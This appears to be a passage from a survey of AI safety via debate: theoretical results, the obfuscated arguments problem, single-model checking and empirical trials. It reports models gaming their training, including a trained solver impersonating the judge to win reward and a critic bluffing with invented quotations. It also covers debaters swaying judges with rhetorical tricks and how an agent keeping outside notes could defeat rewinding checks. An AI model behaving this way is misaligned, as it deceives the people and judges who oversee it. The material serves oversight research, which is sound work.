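The judge does ten additions and then tests whether 899 is prime. A judge who tested ten of the 1,024 numbers at random would find the flaw only about 1 percent of the time. Debate's advantage over random checking grows with the length of the argument, since twenty halvings are enough to narrow a million steps to one. If Alice's total had been right, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct step.

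Bob can do this because he knows the true count for each half. The judge doesn't need to know any of them.

### What the theorems promise

A judge working alone can answer questions in P, and a judge who receives a certificate from one model can answer questions in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with two debaters can answer questions in a much larger class called PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

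For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time and reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. No real model or person meets these conditions. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy.

A person may also have to judge a step without understanding the words in it. Suppose the debaters are arguing about a long proof in a field the judge has never studied. They agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the object is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the object must be unique. This partly answers the objection that expert knowledge doesn't divide into parts a novice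 can judge, but only when the dispute comes down to logic. Irving and colleagues left open how reliably people can make such judgments.

Unlimited computing power is a troublesome assumption, because a real model might know the right answer and be unable to defend it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules that limit the honest side's work. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest version:

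1. Alice writes out the entire computation. Wherever it calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

For instance, Alice might review the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with clear flaws in its methods. Deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgement, and there may be hundreds of studies. If Bob looks for mistakes, a person has to examine only the one study he disputes.

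These rules also cover computations that involve chance, which the halving method handles badly. If each step depends on a coin toss, a dishonest Alice could report heads a thousand times in a row. Any single toss would look plausible, so Bob would have no step to attack. Under the newer rules, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and random numbers from both debaters together determine which one occurs, so neither debater can control it alone. If Bob challenges a probability, the judge tests it by sampling. The guarantee holds only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the final result much.

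The drawback is that Alice has to write out every step in a form that people could check. A model may have learned something from patterns in its training data, and a complete, checkable argument for what it learned might be as long as the data.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied the minimum number of bits a judge must read, counting both the debate and the question's input. If the input has n bits and the answer depends on all of them, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For any question that an efficient debate can decide, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough.

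Suppose a computation consists of 1,048,576 operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob names one that he disputes, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that operation, and the two bits that went into it, for a total of 23 bits, while Alice wrote more than a million. The debaters in this theorem again have unlimited computing power, and the judge has to know which operation belongs at the disputed place. The number of bits also doesn't measure how long a person takes to understand them.

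### Flaws that neither side can find

All of these methods need Bob to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They kept finding tricks that let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to stop them. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

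Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The question is whether it has prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a quick test shows that the number is composite, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.
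- Therefore it has no prime factors.

One of the first two claims must be false, but an honest debater could reliably identify the false one only if they could factor RSA-2048. Before 1903, anyone who knew the result of Lucas's test was in the same position with 2^67 − 1, because they knew it was composite but didn't know its factors.

Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help if Bob doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose he knows only that a 1,024-step argument contains one flaw. He has to guess which half contains it at each of the ten splits, so his chance of reaching it is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if he picked a step at random. The judge would need to hold about 2,360 such debates to have a 90 percent chance of catching Alice, which is more work than reading the whole argument twice.

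The judge can't just side with the debater who says there must be a mistake, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Checking a single step is unlikely to show the judge whether the argument is sound, because almost all the steps in a flawed argument are correct too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof, so the failure to find a factor means little. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too, and in two of them the debaters had written out around 30 claims each and were not yet halfway through.

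To build such an argument, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong. They assert it, argue that it supports their answer, and repeat this many times. Some of the subclaims will be false, and together those are enough to support the false answer, but the debater doesn't know which they are and so can't reveal them.

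An expert's knowledge doesn't always help, because the expert may have reached the right answer in a way that has little to do with the disputed argument. A physicist might see at once that an answer is wrong but be unable to say which of 200 small statements is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

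*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims to know. With RSA-2048, for instance, Bob might multiply two large primes of his own and ask Alice which range contains a factor of the product. If she can't tell, her claims about the ranges for RSA-2048 deserve no weight. This requires Bob to invent similar problems whose answers he already knows, which is possible only in some cases.

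### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* puts the burden on Alice instead. As the prover, she still splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the false one. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes.
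2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. For example, he may say that exactly one of two subclaims is false.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice named, she gains points on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
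5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim and higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random from Bob's first estimate.

In the earlier example of a 1,024-step argument with a flaw that neither side can find, Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. His estimates agree with each other at every level, so Alice gains nothing as the debate narrows to a single step. He puts the probability that this step is correct at 1,023/1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 of a point if the step is correct and loses 1,023/1,024 if it is flawed. Over many debates, her gains and losses cancel out. To gain from Bob's uncertainty, she would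 have to know more than he does about where the flaw is, but the rules assume that he can draw on the same abilities as she can.

This creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,024 steps are correct, but Bob says that one of them is wrong. His estimate for each step is off by less than 0.1 percentage points, so Alice has almost nothing to point to, yet together these errors are enough to make a true claim look false.

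The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, which can tolerate small errors in their parts. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, whatever ε is, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. The chain has a ρ of 1,024 if it is treated as a single split into 1,024 steps that must all hold. If a conclusion rests on a majority vote among studies, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4, because overturning the vote takes errors in about a quarter of the supporting studies.

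In a code review, Alice could make her case more stable by supplying many overlapping tests. Bob may doubt any one of them, but his doubts won't defeat her case unless many tests are misleading at once.

The completeness guarantee is that Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, against any Bob, however powerful. This requires that she is honest, can answer every subclaim, and has a stable way to split the claim at each level. The soundness guarantee is that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. This Bob needs at most a limited multiple of Alice's compute. People who train models this way can therefore use Alice's payoff to judge her accuracy. If it is close to what an honest prover would get, she must be answering almost every question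 correctly.

When a true claim has no stable argument, Alice may fail to defend it, so the checker might not accept it. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using a fragile argument.

The guarantees are weaker in practice than they may sound. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the honest payoff could be as low as 1/4,096 of a point, and the error has to be even smaller to distinguish honest from dishonest provers. The bound on Bob's computing grows with the inverse square of that error and exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so splits have to be small. Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer on some of them. The first version of the proof, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became coauthors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version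 appeared in July 2026.

### Penalizing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in them. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. This repeats until a person judges the last one.

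Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some assumption because 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding one of these. If she had said that exactly 50 papers support it, a single miscounted paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can instead object that her argument is too fragile.

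Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how they combine. If Alice's original answer is wrong, he catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d in each run. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels (d = 3) and ρ is 4, the probability is at least 1 in 64, so 190 runs would catch a wrong answer about 95 percent of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

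This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the soundness guarantee for prover-estimator debate. Each side also has a single honest strategy that works whatever the other side does, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters and judge can learn what a person would say only by asking about particular cases. To find a flaw, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d answers, including any that Bob predicts himself. If a 1,024-step chain is halved ten times to reach single steps, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so ρ^d is 1,024. To be right at least 95 percent of the time, a checker would need at least 922 answers. Changing the rules therefore wouldn't help much with such an argument. The opponent needs some other way of knowing where the flaw is, as Bob had with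 the primes.

Even when a debate leads the judge to the correct verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame, even though nobody asked it about the cause.

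### Choosing the rules for a particular debate

Whoever sets up a debate has to decide whether to assign the debaters' answers or let them choose. In training, Irving and colleagues let them choose, so that no model has to defend an answer it believes is false. In a test of the method, it makes more sense to assign one debater a wrong answer, because a debate between two honest models can't show whether honesty wins. It also helps to make debaters commit to an answer at the start, so that a dishonest one can't change its answer to fit what has already been said.

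When debaters alternate, one gets the last word, which may be an unfair advantage. They can write their statements simultaneously instead, though this may make debate harder for them to learn. Another option is to hold the debate twice, reversing the order the second time, but this doubles the judge's reading. Using copies of the same model for both sides keeps their abilities roughly equal.

A debater should need to refute only one point on which the other's case depends, and the judge should not be swayed by the unanswered points. This differs from a school debating contest, where a team loses marks for leaving any point unanswered. The rule is harder to apply when a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence. Debaters can then state how confident they are in each piece, so that a weak one counts against them only if they overstated their confidence in it.

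The judge should also score debaters in a way that discourages overconfidence. Suppose an honest debater correctly says that something is 98 percent likely, and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano used a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence enough that debaters do best by stating the true probability.

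They also added cross-examination to stop debaters from making vague statements and deciding later what they meant. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of the model. The opponent can question this copy later, and it has no record of which parts of the argument have been attacked since. A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent specific claims to attack, or risk contradicting the copy. Another addition lets a debater dispute whether the subclaims support the conclusion, in case each is true but together they mislead.

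The judge can also reward a debater for showing that the question can't be settled within the length of the debate. Without this option, the debaters have to defend an answer even when the claim should stay unresolved. But winning this way must not be too easy, or debaters will argue in every debate that the question can't be settled.

Organizers choose the number of rounds partly by trial and error. They can ask the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the debate was too short or the method isn't working.

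### Questioning one model instead of two

Debate works only if at least one of the models argues for the truth and is as capable as the other. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that when the honest opponent needs only modest computing power, a debate reduces to questioning a single model, with the same guarantees. A judge who can trust such an opponent can treat it as part of the checker. But people are most likely to need oversight when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

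*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) looks for ways to check claims using only one untrusted model. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that questioning a single prover is enough to verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the proof uses the exact mathematical definition of the computation, and nobody can write out human judgement in that form. When human judgement is a black box and the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all.

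Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, in which the result stays the same if a small share of the answers change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 human judgements and stays the same if up to 5 percent of them change. A model that reports a false result must then have misreported more than 500 judgements. If the judge checks 60 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is under 5 percent. Robustness is much the same restriction as stability, and it also excludes long chains in which every step matters.

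Spot checks work only if the model can't adapt its answers to the other questions it is asked. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. The judge saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking another, so the model answers each question without any memory of the others. An honest model always passes, and a false result passes with a probability of at most one third, which the judge can reduce by repeating the procedure.

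In a small test, an image classifier replaced human judgement. The checker consulted it about 76 times, even for a computation that would otherwise have needed 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind, so an AI agent with access to outside files could defeat it.

Most people who question a single model do so less formally. In a consultancy, which researchers often compare with debate, a model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The model can steer the judge away from the evidence that matters. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) let a person ask a model anything, but count only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule can pick one of its requirements at random and check it against the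 records of rooms and speakers.

The people setting up a debate also allow for mistakes by the person judging it. Suppose each check has a 20 percent chance of exposing a false claim, and the judge rejects a claim as soon as it fails one check. A false claim then has a 4.4 percent chance of surviving 14 checks. If the judge also wrongly fails a true claim on 1 percent of checks, a true claim has an 87 percent chance of surviving 14 checks, but only a 67 percent chance of surviving 40.

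## How well debates have worked in trials

The theorems about debate assume debaters who play perfectly and a judge who never makes a mistake. Researchers have tried debate with ordinary models and people. In a typical trial, two copies of a model argue in plain prose for opposing answers, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. These trials test whether a simpler kind of debate helps fallible judges. They can't confirm or refute the theorems, because the debaters don't follow the formal rules for splitting claims.

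### Judges who cannot see the evidence

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about a passage that the judge could not read except where the debaters quoted it. Judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote evidence that the other side leaves out.

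Debate helped only when the debaters were skilled, and it no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results with model debaters, again using a text that the judge could not see. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further.

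Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to give debaters more information, but it mostly tests whether they can find the right quotation. A stronger model will also reason better than its judge about evidence that both can see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with and without hidden text on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When an article was hidden, judges did better with a debate than on their own, but not better than judges who had read the article. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

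Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score only 50 percent. The researchers also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. In a consultancy, the judge was just as convinced when the model had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen rightly, so training on these verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. In a debate, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones.

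### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied tasks where the judge sees everything. One model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the two can then reply to each other. A weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The study compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. No model has to argue for an answer it believes is wrong, so this is a fairer baseline than the earlier ones.

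The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of colored grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. If a model is right 61 percent of the time, a judge who accepts all its answers is 61 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 38 out of 100.

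| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 10.9 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 1.3 | 82% | 31% |
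| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.6 | 67% | 53% |

The gains are relative to consultancy, and those in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the larger Qwen pair's gain in macro-F1 fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy. The last two columns come from a review of correct verdicts and give the share in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of repeating the debaters.

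The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in every pairing, so this advantage can't explain why debate helped in only three. Elasky and colleagues point to two other conditions. First, the critic has to be better than the judge it is paired with at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good at this as a judge who saw only the answer. Second, the judge has to check the critic's objection. In the same two pairings, judges checked less once a critic had spoken.

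The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a debate in which a critic helped the judge reject a faulty program. The program had to construct a tree, a branching diagram with n nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number s. A node's subtree is the node itself plus everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the smallest sum comes from a root with two branches, which gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A sum of 3 is therefore impossible, but the program would try to build such a tree anyway. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program.

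In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that a program fails when n is 0. The judge confidently dismissed the objection after writing in a table of checks that the program handled 0 as a special case. The program contained no such case and would have printed 4.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic's first statement was enough to produce the whole gain, and leaving out all later replies changed at most 6 percent of verdicts.

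The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the three successful pairings, the judge ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, as it would if it copied the critic. In an update to the post (June 2026), Elasky and colleagues report that one measure of the larger Qwen judge's success was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap is probably because critics err on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges are likely just agreeing with the critic. If so, the judge is relying on the critic to be honest, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

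Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, raised two objections in the comments. He thought that because the critic is free to agree, the method assists a grader rather than setting up a debate between adversaries. He also worried that macro-F1 favors debate, because it rewards judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues conceded the first point. On the second, they calculated that random guessing at the same acceptance rates would produce a gap of only about 1 point between debate and consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code. They had measured a gap of 14 points. Plain accuracy also improved in all three successful pairings.

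### A test to run before relying on debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task. This could be done as follows, where step 6 is an addition to their advice:

1. Collect a random sample of the answers that the judge will have to assess, with ground truth for each.
2. Have the judge assess each answer alone. Count the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects.
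3. Have the critic assess the same answers. If it isn't clearly better than the judge, debate is unlikely to help.
4. Show a fresh copy of the judge each answer with the critic's first statement, and count again. Look separately at the cases where the critic was wrong.
5. Read some of the judge's explanations to see whether it worked through the objections itself.
6. Give the judge some right answers with plausible but false objections. A judge who copies the critic will reject them.

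A trial needs about 300 wrong answers for each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the false acceptance rate from 30 to 20 percent. It needs fewer if the judge assesses the same answers with both methods. Ground truth is hardest to get for the claims that most need a debate. Trials can instead use past claims that have since been settled, but the results may not apply to new claims if those are harder.

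### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

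Among people who saw a debate, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which matches an increase from 38 to 53 out of 92 people. In a separate group that saw a consultancy, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. On balance, debate moved people toward the correct choice, but 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left more room to improve.

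Confident verdicts were more often correct. Of all the participants who read a debate and then judged the same statements, 61 percent chose correctly. Among the 28 percent who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, three quarters did. An overseer could therefore treat a claim as unresolved when the verdict is less confident. Combining verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and took majority votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43 to 63 percent. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

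Most model judges did not become more accurate after the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Apart from Gemma, these models were right about 85 percent of the time or more before the debate, so they had much less room to improve than the human judges did.

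To make the comparison more even, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the topic, which lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50 percent. GPT-4o then gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while the other three large models showed no clear change. But a model told to believe something isn't mistaken in the way a person is, because it may keep to the belief to follow its instructions, however good the arguments against it are. The results therefore support the title's claim about people better than its claim about models.

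In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges also gave up right answers during discussion more often than wrong ones (17 percent of the time when they were right, 9 percent when they were wrong). In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often (28 percent, compared with 11 percent for right answers).

Debaters can also sway people with rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to read one AI debate each about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: dwelling on the first information given, slipping in logical fallacies, using needless jargon, or writing at greater length. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent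 confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used the trick, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none the opposite way. Ordinary rhetoric may therefore have a weaker effect than they measured. However, training a debater to win similarly selects for whatever persuades the judge.

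Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This difference may not be due to speaking order, because the study used only four stories and the same side spoke first in every version of a story. The honest side may have had an easier case in the two stories where it spoke first.

The 30 percent of readers who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other readers. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the rest 46 percent. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to focus on such evidence would help, or whether these people were better at the task to begin with.

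### When a few fact-checks make a judge worse

It seems obvious that a judge who can check some of the debaters' facts should do better than one who can't. A small experiment found the opposite. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, with three debates per question. The debaters had a page-long description of each world, but the judge did not. The judge could ask another model a limited number of questions about whether the description supported a particular statement. The figures show how often the dishonest debater won:

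| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Fact-checking led to new mistakes in two ways. Sometimes the judge picked a statement by the honest debater that was essentially true, and the fact-checker rejected it. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment and no dispute, but the fact-checker answered no. About 60 percent of the larger judge's new mistakes were of this kind. At other times the judge picked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and trusted that side more once the fact-checker confirmed it. This accounted for about 80 percent of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

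A better fact-checker might solve the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because a confirmed fact is of little use unless the judge understands what follows from it. More queries may eventually help, but the 20-query test covered only 39 debates, and the larger judge would have had a nearly even chance of getting all 39 right with no queries. That judge's 98 percent success rate without any knowledge of these worlds also suggests that the wrong answers were easy to spot, so the experiment provides little evidence about skilled deception.

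### Training models to debate

Apart from the people in the 2023 study, the debaters in these trials were models that nobody had trained to win debates. The original proposal was to train them, which could make them more informative or better at fooling the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first success, with debaters assigned sides on questions about a text. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a 2026 post by Gould and colleagues, tested a substitute for training that takes less compute on ten programming questions. A model writes up to 20 answers, and the one that does best with the judge is used. When the judge saw only the answers, selecting them this way won more approval from the judge but made the judge less accurate, an effect that disappeared when a critic was added.

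Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, carried out full training at Google DeepMind. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model with rewards from another model. Here the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed while a stronger Gemini model trained on competition-style math problems. The stronger model played two roles:

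1. As Alice, it wrote a solution.
2. As Bob, it read the solution and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her with true labels, so that she was rewarded for answers that were actually correct. On problems outside the training set, her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without Bob, 74.7 percent with him and 77.3 percent with true labels. Compared with training without Bob, debate raised her peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is 45 percent of the 4.7-point gain from true labels.

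Debate raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, but it made a bigger difference later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when Bob was included. A developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than the 2-point difference suggests.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or from an opponent. The rate of impersonation reached about 90 percent before training was a third complete. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

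Bob also needed restraints. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. If Bob nearly always wins, Alice gets much the same reward for right and wrong solutions and learns little. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. This kept the two sides balanced, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

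Even with the limit, Bob increasingly argued to win rather than following his instructions. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did. Instead, he pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped and quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The two experiments also used different models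 and training methods, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. But the critic in Kenton's early runs also exploited the judge, so the danger isn't limited to easy problems.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored her accuracy almost to its level with one critique and the normal judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help, as in the trials by Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge is easy to bluff and the critic has learned to exploit this.

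It was also hard to train Bob, the critic model, to persuade the judge of the truth. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on true labels, it became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, because the judge limited what even an honest critic could achieve.

### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

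*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes having models collaborate instead of compete. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the specific point their disagreement comes from. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested debate on 620 questions from graduate-level benchmarks where the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were right about 20 percent of the time on their own, 49.2 percent after a debate, 57.0 percent after reading two separate arguments, and 62.1 percent after a collaborative discussion. Debate therefore did no better than choosing one of the two models at random, which would be right 50 percent of the time.

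The judge deserves little credit for the improvement. The models reached agreement on 607 of the questions, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often the models persuaded each other of the correct answer. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have given 64.6 percent accuracy, slightly more than the collaborative method. A checker could identify the better model from a small sample of questions with known answers.

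Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this method requires honest models. If the two models agree on a wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it, a problem the researchers call an agreement trap. Collaboration also lost its advantage with more capable judges, who did about 3 points better with debate. It may improve answers from models that people already trust, but it offers little protection against a deceptive model.

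### Why the results differ

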